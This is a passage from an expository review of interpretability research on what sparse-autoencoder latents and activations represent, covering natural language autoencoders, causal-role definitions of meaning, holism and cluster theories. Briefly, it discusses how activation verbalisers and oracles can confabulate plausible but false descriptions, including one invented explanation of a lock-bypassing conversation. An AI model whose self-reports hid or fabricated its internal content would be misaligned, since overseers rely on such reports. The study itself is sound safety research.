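Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study a latent using only its encoder vector and decoder direction, without running text through the model. They take the dot product of the encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are those that tend to activate the latent. To find which tokens the latent makes more likely, they look for the highest dot products between the decoder direction and the vectors the model uses in its final step to score possible next tokens. One latent in Gemma 2 9B promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust", and another promotes words for "your" in several languages.

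Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. The cutoff for each measure is its median in one layer, which is two thirds of the way through the model for decoder directions and early in the model for encoder vectors. By this standard, the decoder directions of about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 are semantic, with more of them in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, encoder vectors often match coherent groups of tokens in the earliest layers but almost never do after the first third of the model, while the share of decoder directions that do rises from near zero at the start to over 50% in the last layer. Latents in this model mostly recognise input words in early layers and predict output words in late ones. The "coff" latent is in layer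 29 of 32, so it may have more to do with producing those letters than with coffee.

To check the decoder scores, Liu and Deng switched off individual latents on the prompts that activate them most. They measured the change in the model's score for the token each latent was supposed to promote. The change was larger than for a comparable non-semantic latent in at least 88% of pairs at every layer they tested, and usually many times larger. This is good evidence that the decoder scores predict real effects, but it doesn't test the encoder scores.

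The definition of "semantic" is too broad in one way and too narrow in another. A latent in Gemma 2 9B that promotes "ex", "EX", "exh" and "EXC" counts as semantic, although those tokens are mainly similar in spelling. A latent about Obama might promote "Honolulu", "Michelle" and "Senate", but it would probably fail because those words look nothing alike. Liu and Deng point out that a latent that fails might still influence which positions the next layer attends to, an effect that no list of words would reveal.

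Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had a language-model agent write separate labels for the two sides. The agent tests each label and revises it for up to ten rounds. The label for the input side gets a score that combines two measures:

input score = 2 × coverage × rejection / (coverage + rejection)

Coverage is the share of prompts fitting the label that activate the latent. Rejection is the share of near-miss prompts that don't activate it. A label as broad as "any text" might have a coverage of 1, but its rejection, and so its score, would be 0. This score improves on the correlation score because it involves a deliberate search for counterexamples. However, the near misses are close in *meaning*, so a test of "coffee" would be more likely to include "tea" than a word with similar spelling, such as "coffin".

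For the output side, the researchers turn the latent up and see which next tokens become more or less likely. A label scores higher for covering promoted tokens and lower for covering suppressed ones. The agent also writes a sentence on how the two sides relate, and the same language model that runs the agent rates it from 1 to 5.

Of 250 latents in Gemma 2 2B, 215 had good labels both for what they respond to and for what they promote. The two labels expressed the same concept for only 29% of these latents and different but related concepts for 64%. For the other 7%, the researchers found no connection. A latent that responds to tourism promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. One that responds to "progress" promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". These percentages depend on how finely one divides concepts, since trucks and freight could reasonably count as one topic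 or two.

One of the latents is publicly labeled "Mswati III, monarch of Swaziland", and it does respond to mentions of Mswati and Swaziland. But it promotes the tokens "Prince", "Royal" and "King". A researcher looking at the input might say that the latent refers to one man, whereas the output suggests that it ascribes royalty, a property of many people. The output test can't rule out reference, because it measures only the latent's effect on the next token. The latent might also help later layers retrieve facts about Mswati in particular, as the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B seem to do for some people.

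### Meaning as a causal role

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, go further and define a latent's meaning by its place in the causal chain from prompt to output. On this definition, a latent means "plural subject" if plural subjects activate it and its activity causes plural verbs. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M, a very small model, and used pairs of prompts such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees".

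They first look for latents whose values for singular and plural prompts barely overlap. They then give a latent in the plural prompt the value it has in the singular one, and measure how far the model's preference for singular verbs over plural ones moves:

strength = (preference after the change − plural preference) / (singular preference − plural preference)

Suppose the preference is 2 for the singular prompt and −1 for the plural prompt, a difference of 3. If the change raises the plural prompt's preference to 0.5, the strength is 1.5/3, or 0.5, which means the latent accounts for half of the difference. The preference is calculated from 367 pairs of verbs to avoid mistaking an effect on "is" and "are" for an effect on grammatical number.

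When Solinsky and Pakhomov turned up one latent at the end of prompts like these, it strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. On the same prompts without intervention, its value followed the number of the nearer noun ("woman"), not the subject ("dogs"). So Pythia doesn't use it to make the verb agree with a distant subject, even though steering alone would have suggested that it does. This is a reason to be cautious about any label based on steering, including the labels for people and places.

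Their main finding is that almost all the latents that carried a noun's number were active for plurals, and almost none for singulars. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they tested every latent of an SAE for the token embeddings and found only one important latent for the singular. The models seem to treat a noun as singular unless something marks it as plural. A catalogue of labels would therefore have an entry for "plural" and usually none for "singular", even though the models distinguish the two. This fits Harding's view that the primary vehicle is the pattern across inputs, since the absence of activity also carries information.

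Solinsky and Pakhomov also claim that language from these models can't denote anything, because the models have no bodies or senses and have never encountered the things they write about. Their experiments don't test this, because they trace causes only from the prompt to the next token and leave out whatever might connect the prompt to the world. On a community account of names, reference comes from that omitted part of the causal chain.

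### Reading a vector directly

A label based on example texts is an inference from the latent's behaviour. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a latent's decoder direction to the activations inside a language model and fine-tunes the later layers to write the latent's label, without showing the model any example texts. On latents it hadn't trained on, the best version, built on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with the existing label for 56% of a large sample that had passed strict quality checks. A version built on Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, agreed for about 4% at a late layer. As Meng and colleagues note, agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, because the existing labels come from example texts. If the labelling model had written "coffee" for a latent that fires on "coff", a verbaliser that wrote "coffee" would repeat the error and still count as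 agreeing.

The same technique works on whole activations, where it was first used. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert an activation into a prompt and have an ordinary language model describe the activation's content, with no special training. Morand and colleagues' method for recovering a name from one activation is similar. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) say in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training a model to do this works substantially better, but usually requires examples for which researchers already know what the activation encodes. Their own method doesn't need such examples.

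### A natural language autoencoder, step by step

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into English text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

The first copy is the verbaliser. Its prompt asks for an explanation of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, after adjusting its length, so that the vector enters the network where a word normally would. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the passages but never sees the activation. A learned map converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

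FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the estimates) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 1 and the estimates give 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

The verbaliser produced nonsense at first, because it had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. So Anthropic's researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a model would need to be "thinking about" to predict the next word. They trained both copies on these summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for text that helped the reconstructor, which raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to its earlier style.

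In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 has read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the verbaliser's text mentions a verse about a rabbit, although no rabbit has appeared yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in this text, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. When they added the difference between the two to Claude's real activation, Claude no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. They report that this steering works about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no such effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in the smaller Haiku 3.5, at a different layer.

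### Whether the words come from the activation

The verbaliser is a full language model with all of the original model's knowledge. If an activation carried only "US president" and "raised in Hawaii", the verbaliser could infer the rest and write "Barack Obama". A reader would then wrongly conclude that the activation itself picked out an individual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, and add that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given phrase.

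Some claims can be checked against the text that the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder, claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, claims about an entity 28%, and claims about a detail 24%. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as a source, though the passage didn't mention it.

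This resembles the mistake in which Morand and colleagues' method produced "Carlo Mazzone" for Roberto Mancini. In both cases the general area is right but the individual is wrong. The activation may carry only the general area, with the reader filling in a plausible name, or it may carry the right name and the reader fails to extract it. We can't tell which from the error rate alone. The error rate may also be slightly too high. *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* is the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty. If a passage cited the annals in English, a judge looking for the exact title would count a correct reference as an error, as Morand and colleagues had to do with "Yangon" for "Rangoon".

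A high FVE doesn't show that a description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two autoencoders trained for Qwen2.5-7B, one with Claude's usual summaries and the other with summaries that Claude was asked to make false. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second reached 0.68, even though 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Even the first one's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 has a lower FVE, 0.61, but is far more accurate about the text.

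The authors suggest that a few true details may account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. Even when Claude invented things, it usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with that last word, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also vary with the text in ways that the reconstructor learns to decode. Reinforcement learning removes material that doesn't vary with the text. When the authors added a call to destroy Carthage to every summary, the verbaliser soon stopped writing it.

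Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it, and say that reconstruction requires only the first. Keith Donnellan's example of a party guest who asks about "the man drinking a martini" illustrates the same distinction. If the man has water in his glass, the description is false, but the listener may still know whom the guest means. A reconstructor could likewise learn to match a false description to the right activation.

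Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. But a false statement remains false when translated, so the test can't detect false statements that the reconstructor uses as identifiers. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim generally hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the difference was too noisy to verify single claims. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and they treat such repetition as a sign of reliability.

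*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests more directly for the reader's own contribution. It scores a list of candidate phrases against an activation, then scores the same list against a different activation. If the ranking stayed the same, it would have to come from the phrases rather than the activation.

The opposite worry is that a description may add nothing to what researchers could learn by prompting the model with the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on material that includes English essays by people with nine different native languages. Qwen3-8B had to identify hidden attributes, such as the writer's native language, from either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations. It did better with the descriptions under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. So the descriptions bring out information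 that is missing from the model's answers when it is prompted with the text. However, the verbaliser might be drawing conclusions from the activation that the original model never draws, in which case the information would be present in the activation but unused by the model.

Asking a model questions about activations makes it easier for the model to invent things. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines an activation oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the model that answers a question about activations in its prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some, rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. A question such as "Is this about Obama?" already contains the name, so an oracle could say yes because the answer is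 plausible. If an autoencoder produces the name unprompted, that is somewhat better evidence that the activations are about Obama.

### Topics and statements

The labels of the active latents form a list of topics with strengths. A list containing *kill* and *humans* can't distinguish Chalmers's two propositions, "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans", unless some latent also marks the negation. A list of topics also can't show whether Ann or Tim has the jam. A sentence can express who has what, or a false claim about someone, as when Luke texts that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. So if an activation does refer to a person and ascribe something to them, a description in sentences could express this, unlike a bare list of topics.

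A verbaliser is a language model, so it writes sentences whatever activation it receives. If an activation carried only *Obama* and *Hawaii* as topics, the verbaliser would very likely write that Obama grew up in Hawaii. The grammar of its description is therefore poor evidence that the activation has a similar structure.

One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing this. They told Claude Opus 4.6, in a line of code, that even numbers would earn a reward, and then asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one. They edited the verbaliser's description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and added the resulting difference to one activation. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The description was still about even numbers, and only what it said of them had changed. (The setup is delicate,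 and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.)

Šekrst and Geld object that this doesn't show a belief, since Claude might respond in the same way to an instruction. For the question of structure, a bigger problem is that the edit replaced the topic *reward* with *penalty*, so a list of topics could have had the same effect. A stricter test would change "Ann saw Tim" to "Tim saw Ann" in the description, which keeps the topics the same, and check whether the model's answer about who saw whom changes.

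## Whether a part of an activation is a part of its meaning

Even if an activation at the word "king" breaks down into latents for royalty, men and leaders, its content may not break down in the same way. Masip and colleagues take the breakdown of activations as a working assumption, treating a layer's activation as a linear combination of the features it encodes. The claim about content needs its own argument, because a vehicle and its content needn't have the same structure. For example, a single flag on a ship can mean "I have a diver down". The diver is part of that content, but no part of the flag stands for the diver.

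Philosophers disputed this about people's thoughts long before language models existed. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, notes that the contents of our thoughts have parts that recombine, and asks what in the brain explains this. Some philosophers think the vehicles of thought, the brain states that carry these contents, must have matching parts, like the words in a sentence. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, allow that the vehicles may not have such parts.

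### What rebuilding an activation can establish

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up directions. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, uses an analogy to argue that this does not show that the directions are the activation's parts and their contents the parts of its content. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be duplicates, and one could rebuild many different words by recombining them. Words that share a column have part of their printed shape in common, which has nothing to do with what they mean.

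Arithmetic supports the analogy, because any vector is a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways:

(3, 4) = (3, 0) + (0, 4) = (1, 1) + (2, 3) = (−5, 9) + (8, −5)

An SAE narrows the choice of parts by requiring one dictionary to work for millions of activations, with only a few entries active for each. But a stock of reusable columns is efficient too, so efficiency can't be what gives a part its meaning.

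Grindrod accepts that people can interpret many latents, which is an advantage over the columns. The two also differ in how swapping a part affects meaning. Replacing the column containing "a" with one containing "o" turns "cat" into "cot", "pat" into "pot" and "hat" into "hot", and the meaning changes differently each time. In word vectors, by contrast, the direction from "king" towards "queen" also leads from "uncle" towards "aunt". This suggests that a better test than reconstruction is whether a part of a vehicle makes the same contribution in many different wholes. If it does, it is a good candidate for carrying a part of the content.

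### Selective effects and shared parts

Parts can also explain why a network treats many inputs alike. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a network that groups cats together. Different cats all score highly for furriness, pointed ears and many other properties, so their activations lie near one another and form a "cat" region. If this is right, a new cat's activation falls in the region because the cat has those properties. Knowing only that cats' activations lie close together would not explain why the new one does too.

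The evidence from changing parts of an activation is more complicated. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines three latents that each steer a model's writing towards the philosophy of mind. Suppressing one of them damaged one kind of philosophical content, and the model substituted material associated with the other two. Suppressing all three removed the philosophical content from the text but left its template intact. Suppressing three other latents, which carried content unrelated to philosophy, also damaged the output, but differently, so the effect depends on which latents are suppressed and not only on how many.

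Turning the latents up gave a similar result. When the researchers added all three directions while the model answered prompts on unrelated subjects such as recipes and engines, philosophical vocabulary appeared in 32 of 36 outputs. When they added only one direction at the same setting, it appeared in none of 45. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the combined push may have been much stronger as well as more varied. Three perpendicular directions of length 1 add up to a vector of length √3, or about 1.73.

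These results support the view that activations have parts with their own contents, but the parts may be larger than latents. If a model can replace one latent's contribution with those of two others, the three together may be a better unit than any one of them.

### Word meanings and the residuum problem

Grindrod argues mainly against the "feature composition view", on which the meaning of a word in a language model consists of the contents of the active latents. On this view, "king" might combine *masculine*, *royal*, *leader* and *head of family*. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model would remove *ferocious* and *large* from its vector for "lion" and add *cuddly* and *soft*. The view resembles Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor's 1963 theory that word meanings are built from a limited stock of basic meanings. The main difference is that latents can contribute to different degrees.

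To see how this might work in practice, Grindrod looks at the word "growing" early in *Moby Dick*, where the narrator describes himself as growing grim about the mouth. In an SAE that Anthropic trained on a one-layer transformer, only four latents contribute noticeably:

| What the latent responds to | Its likely role here |
|---|---|
| Forms of the word "grow" | The word itself |
| Words ending in "-ing" | The form of the word |
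| Words that often precede "me", "my" or "myself" | The first-person narrator |
| Verbs for physical actions, or perhaps verbs that go with parts of the body | The mouth |

This is a favourable example, since most words activate more latents and some of those are hard to interpret. Even this example doesn't look like a definition, because one latent responds to "grow" and so carries nearly all of the word's meaning, while the others add grammar and context.

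Fodor came to reject the theory he had proposed with Katz, partly because of what he called the residuum problem. Suppose the meaning of "red" consists of *coloured* plus whatever distinguishes red from other colours. If meanings really have parts, we should be able to remove *coloured* and keep the rest. But nothing could have the distinctive quality of red without being coloured. The remainder is therefore either not a possible meaning or already enough to pick out red, in which case *coloured* was redundant. Grindrod adds that the problem is worse if parts can be present to different degrees, since it is unclear what "king" would mean with *royal* at half strength. Grindrod leaves the problem open.

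The half-strength case may be less puzzling for an activation than for a definition. If it's unclear from a text whether "king" means a monarch or a chess piece, a model could reasonably activate *royal* at half strength. The activation strength would then reflect how strongly the context supports the royal reading, rather than how much royalty belongs to the concept of a king.

Networks also use parts that are logically redundant. The word "short" always begins with "S", yet in Chanin and colleagues' experiment the latent for "short" influenced Gemma's answers about the first letter only through its "S" component. Later layers seem to require that component in a form they can use. Fodor's argument shows that one content can make another redundant, but not that the part of the vehicle carrying the redundant content has no causal role.

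Grindrod also argues that latents are too specific to be the building blocks of meaning. A random sample of 25 latents from Gemma 2 2B includes ones for roofs, air conditioning, video compression standards and pilots' credentials. Larger SAEs make this worse, because a dictionary of tens of millions of latents has far more entries than the language has words, so its latents need not be basic.

### Meaning as position among other vectors

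Grindrod replaces composition with a form of holism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words. In a language model, words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. A word's neighbours matter, rather than the numbers in its vector. Rotating a whole set of vectors changes nearly every number but leaves all the distances the same. Two models with different numbers of dimensions can also both place "king" close to "queen" and "prince".

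Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two words may be close in one space and far apart in another, so a theory based on similarity must say which space counts. Grindrod replies that no single space has to count, because each represents the network of relations between words to some extent. Researchers can compare spaces by checking whether a word has the same nearest neighbours in each.

Latents are nodes in this network alongside the words. But there is always another direction between any two, which would give the network infinitely many nodes. Grindrod responds that meanings are mostly discrete even though the space is continuous. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet has neighbouring latents for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, but nobody would expect a meaningful latent halfway between them.

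If latents are nodes in the network, they have content. So Grindrod's argument, if it succeeds, shows only that word meanings aren't built from the contents of latents. It leaves open whether the content of an activation is built from them. An activation at "growing" may carry more than the word's meaning, such as the word's form, the narrator's point of view and a prediction of what comes next. A latent for "-ing" can contribute to this content without being part of what "growing" means.

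Holism also needs evidence that the network uses these relations. When a model reads "king" in a text that doesn't mention a queen, it usually has no activation for "queen" to compare with the one for "king". The clearest exception is the final step, where the model compares the last activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. A researcher can measure the distance between any two activations, but the model doesn't use most of those distances to produce its output.

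### Beliefs and goals

Chalmers gives a different reason to look beyond single latents. He distinguishes *conceptual* interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from *propositional* interpretability, which identifies its attitudes to whole propositions, such as beliefs and goals. Knowing which concepts a system is using doesn't tell us which proposition it represents, and even knowing the proposition doesn't tell us the system's attitude to it. A system that represents the proposition that an earthquake has happened might believe it, suppose it for the sake of argument or want to make it true.

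His long-term aim is a "thought log", an automatic record of a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. Running an SAE alongside a model would produce only a log of active features, and some of these would not be concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that is active when the model flatters someone, but a person can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

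Chalmers allows that a few latents might correspond to propositions, such as *it is sunny*, but thinks it "out of the question" that every proposition has its own. Arithmetic supports this. With 1,000 people and 200 countries, a network needs 1,200 parts to represent each person and each country, but 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 to have a separate part for every proposition about who lives where. It needs far fewer parts if it represents Greg living in Italy by combining a part for Greg with a part for Italy, as long as something records that they go together.

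He sees 2024 work by Feng and others as a step in this direction. They trained one probe to find names and another to find countries, then used a third to detect which name and country the model had bound together. The output is a proposition such as *Greg lives in Italy*. The method builds on the binding tags Feng and Steinhardt found, and works only for a few kinds of fact the researchers choose in advance.

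So the argument that a list of concepts is not enough doesn't favour whole activations over their parts. In this method, the vehicle of a proposition is two parts of activations at different token positions and a relation between them, so it spans more than one activation but includes only part of each. Chalmers also points out that a system could have beliefs without a language of thought, so a log entry that reads like a sentence wouldn't show that the network contains anything structured like a sentence.

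Many beliefs may not be in a network's activations. Chalmers distinguishes judgements that are active at a given time, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights. A model writing a recipe need not have any activation that represents that Paris is the capital of France, but it would still answer correctly if someone asked what the capital is.

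### Clusters as vehicles

*Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (Shea 2007) argues that the vehicles of content, the entities that bear it, are clusters of activations. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea 2003) sets out this idea at length. Shea opposes what he calls the microfeatural assumption, that each unit in a layer represents some small property and a pattern of activity represents the combination. He argues that on this assumption, contents become long and disjointed, adding one unit changes the content of every pattern, and two networks that perform the same task rarely share any contents. Treating directions as the vehicles avoids some of these problems, but the last one returns with SAEs when training with a different seed produces different latents.

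To find clusters, researchers record a layer's activations for all the training examples that the network classifies correctly, and look for groups of activations that lie close together. An early example comes from NETtalk, a 1987 network that converted English spelling into speech sounds. Its task was to identify individual sounds, but the activations in its middle layer also formed separate clusters for vowels and consonants.

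Shea's main argument is based on the fact that trained networks often classify new examples correctly. The exact activations for these examples are new, but they fall into existing clusters, so explaining the network's success requires mentioning the cluster and the property that its members share. Failures support the same reasoning. In an unpublished project that philosophers often cite, researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it failed completely on new photographs. It had learned to respond to the light, because all the original pictures with tanks were taken in the morning and all those without were taken in the afternoon.

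On this account, a cluster means that the current input has a certain property. The cluster's members share this property, it distinguishes them from members of other clusters, and it is relevant to the network's task. This content is a complete claim, which is false if the input lacks the property. Shea warns against treating a cluster as standing for just one constituent of a proposition. On this view, the Obama cluster among the clusters of mentions that Sakata and colleagues found would mean something like "this name stands for Obama". No part of the vehicle would correspond to Obama alone, as his name does in a sentence.

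In the radical version of Shea's proposal, all activations in a cluster count as the same vehicle. In the modest version, the vector at the centre of each cluster is a basic vehicle, and every other activation gets its content as a combination of these centres. The modest version is close to the idea behind an SAE's dictionary, so it conflicts with treating neurons as the basic units but hardly with treating directions that way.

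The radical version depends on the claim that nearby activations get similar treatment from the next layer. But a unit in the next layer responds to w·h, the dot product of its weights with the activation. Suppose w = (1, 0). Then:

for h = (2, 0), w·h = 2

for h = (2, 10), w·h = 2

for h = (3, 0), w·h = 3

The unit treats the first two activations identically although they are ten apart, and distinguishes the first from the third although they are only one apart. Shea acknowledges that a network's weights can bring distant activations together, but he replies that only closeness guarantees similar treatment whatever the weights are. That is true, but a trained network has particular weights, and its behaviour depends on what those weights respond to.

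Whole-activation clusters also fit small classifiers better than language models. NETtalk had one task, whereas a language model's activation for a name may represent the person, the language of the text and the name's grammatical role. Grouping the same activations by language would produce different groups from grouping them by person. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) combines the two approaches by sorting activations into clusters and then learning a separate dictionary of directions for each one. A direction could then have one content in prose and another in computer code. Shea himself says his theory doesn't extend to conceptual thought, where the same constituents appear in many combinations.

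### How much of an activation is about Mary

A case study in *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measures how much of an activation a set of labelled parts accounts for. It uses GPT-2 small and prompts with sixteen names, of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 9 activations at the last token. Every name had at least one latent that was strongly active when that person was receiving something and only weakly active when they were giving it.

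The full SAE explained 99.7% of the variance in the activation, while the fifteen latents that best distinguished the names in these roles explained 30.7%. Munigety concludes that interpreting an activation as representing that Mary is the recipient describes about a third of what it encodes.

Of the fifteen latents behind that figure, the ten most selective each belong to a different name. The most selective one explains 3.4% of the variance, the top five 11.1% and the top ten 21.2%, so each adds roughly 2%. But these are averages over all the prompts, including those where the answer is another name and the latent barely activates. If a latent contributed only when its own name was the answer, which happens in about one prompt in sixteen, an average of 2% would mean about 16 × 2% = 32% on those prompts. Mary's latent might therefore explain close to a third of the variance when the answer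 is "Mary", though the real figure is probably lower because the latents also respond weakly to other prompts.

However, a part's share of the variance doesn't measure its share of the content. Suppose one part of an activation is +1 if Mary gets the book and −1 if Tom does, and an unrelated part is +10 if they are in a park and −10 if they are in a shop. If each case is equally common, the variances are 1 and 100. The first part accounts for less than 1% of the total variance but contains all the information about who gets the book. Similarly, some of the 69% of the variance that the fifteen latents leave unexplained may also concern Mary.

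The result is therefore evidence against "this activation represents Mary" only if that is meant as a complete description. If it means that Mary is one of several things the activation represents, it is compatible with any percentage above zero. The 99.7% is also weak evidence about SAEs in general, because Munigety trained this one on 2,000 prompts with nearly the same wording.

Removing the latents gives more direct evidence about whether parts of an activation have their own content. Switching off one latent reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name by a little under a fifth when that latent's name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. This selective effect supports attributing content to parts. But with all fifteen latents switched off, the model still chose the right name for 98.4% of prompts. The rest of the activation may contain enough information, or later layers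 may retrieve the name again, since an attention head in layer 10 also brings it to this position.

Munigety then tried eight names that were not in the SAE's training data. GPT-2 still got every answer right, but the SAE did not have a separate latent for each name. The same latent was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. As with the London boroughs that had no latent of their own, the dictionary lacks distinctions that the model makes.

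None of this is evidence about whether the latent refers to a person, because the Mary in these prompts is not a particular person. At the last token, the latent's content could just be that the next word is "Mary".

### The strong feature hypothesis

Finding some parts with clear contents does not show that activations consist entirely of such parts. In 2024 Lewis Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used the name "strong feature hypothesis" for a view that Smith thought had shaped much of the field without anyone stating it clearly. The hypothesis is that everything a network represents has its own direction, and that each of these directions has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. A large enough catalogue of directions would then completely describe the network. Smith accepted that networks represent some things this way, but doubted that they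 represent everything this way.

One of Smith's objections concerns intermediate steps. A program that repeats an operation may keep a counter, which is a distinct part with a definite job but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If networks contain similar parts, nobody could label them by looking at the texts that activate them, because their role only makes sense within the larger computation.

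Another objection is that a system can represent something without having any part that stands for it, an idea Smith takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player might have an explicit mental picture of the board, but choosing a move from that picture is much the same problem as choosing one from the real board. At some point the player must simply be disposed to respond in the right way. Similarly, a network could move its knights correctly because many small processes work together, with no part that represents the rule.

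Dennett's point is persuasive for rules and standing knowledge, which fits Chalmers's view that a network holds standing beliefs in its weights. It is less persuasive against the idea that activations represent whom a text is about. If a model answers differently depending on whether a prompt is about Obama or Biden, its activations must differ between the two cases. But that difference need not lie along a single direction or make sense in isolation.

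Smith later wrote that the original criticism had been too cautious, and that SAEs are useful for exploring a model but don't reveal its true variables. Current definitions of a feature are also more modest. The definition Barez and colleagues give covers curved sets of activations as well as single directions, and doesn't imply that a list of features would be complete.

### Several vehicles, and several purposes

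A network may use more than one kind of vehicle. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that transformers represent some things by directions and others by distances between activations. Attention makes the distances usable because it takes the dot product of vectors from two token positions, and the result affects later computation. Older recurrent networks compressed all the preceding text into one vector and had no operation for comparing two positions. The same relation between activations could therefore carry content in a transformer but not in a recurrent network.

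Mallory also distinguishes several formats. Some vehicles work like arbitrary names, such as the numbers that certain systems assign to tokens, where the closeness of two numbers has no meaning. Others have an analogue format, in which their arrangement mirrors one in the world. Analogue vehicles are structural representations only if the network computes with the relations between them. On this view, activations that lay out dates in a line are analogue, and whether they are also structural depends on whether later layers compute with the relations between positions on the line.

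This is a claim about what networks contain, and experiments could prove it wrong. Williams and colleagues instead defend pluralism about explanation. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the one true level. A single activity at one level, such as a neuron's firing, is a whole mechanism at the level below. They conclude that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

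The comparison with biology works better for some choices than for others. Cells make up organs, so accounts of the two can both be true and fit together. But two SAEs trained with different seeds are alternative divisions at the same level, and one may be worse than the other at predicting what the model does. If so, the difference between them is a matter of fact, and the researcher's purpose doesn't justify choosing the worse one.

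Complete knowledge of the network's causal workings would settle some of these disagreements, such as whether a direction makes the same contribution in every context and whether attention uses a particular distance. It might not settle the choice between Chalmers's propositional explanations and purely algorithmic ones. He thinks that an algorithmic account will often predict an AI system's behaviour better, whereas an account in terms of beliefs and goals gives reasons that people can follow and generalisations that the algorithm obscures. An engineer who wants to fix a spelling error and a safety researcher who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous goal could reasonably choose different units.

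Researchers sometimes try to settle this question by assuming that the right units exist in the world. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes causal representation learning, which presupposes that a set of real underlying factors generated the data. Researchers can check whether a network's parts match these factors in an artificial dataset of coloured shapes, where the factors are known, but nobody knows what the factors are in ordinary text, or whether Obama would be one of them or a combination of several.

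The dispute between directions and clusters contains both kinds of disagreement. Where the two make the same predictions, which one to call the vehicle is a matter of convenience. They make different predictions if someone moves an activation out of its cluster without changing how far it extends along the direction. The model's answer should change if cluster membership matters, but stay the same if only the direction matters, as with the unit that gave the same output for (2, 0) and (2, 10).

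## Controls and interventions that test a claim about content

Moving an activation out of its cluster could show whether clusters or directions carry content, but only if the model's answer changes for the reason the researcher has in mind. Probes, sparse autoencoders and edited activations can all give convincing results for other reasons. Researchers can control for most of these, and a stronger claim needs more controls.

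### Six strengths of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. Suppose a researcher associates a direction in layer 3 with Obama:

| Level | What the researcher has to show | The claim about Obama |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder beats a guess made without the activation | Layer 3 carries some information about whether a text mentions Obama |
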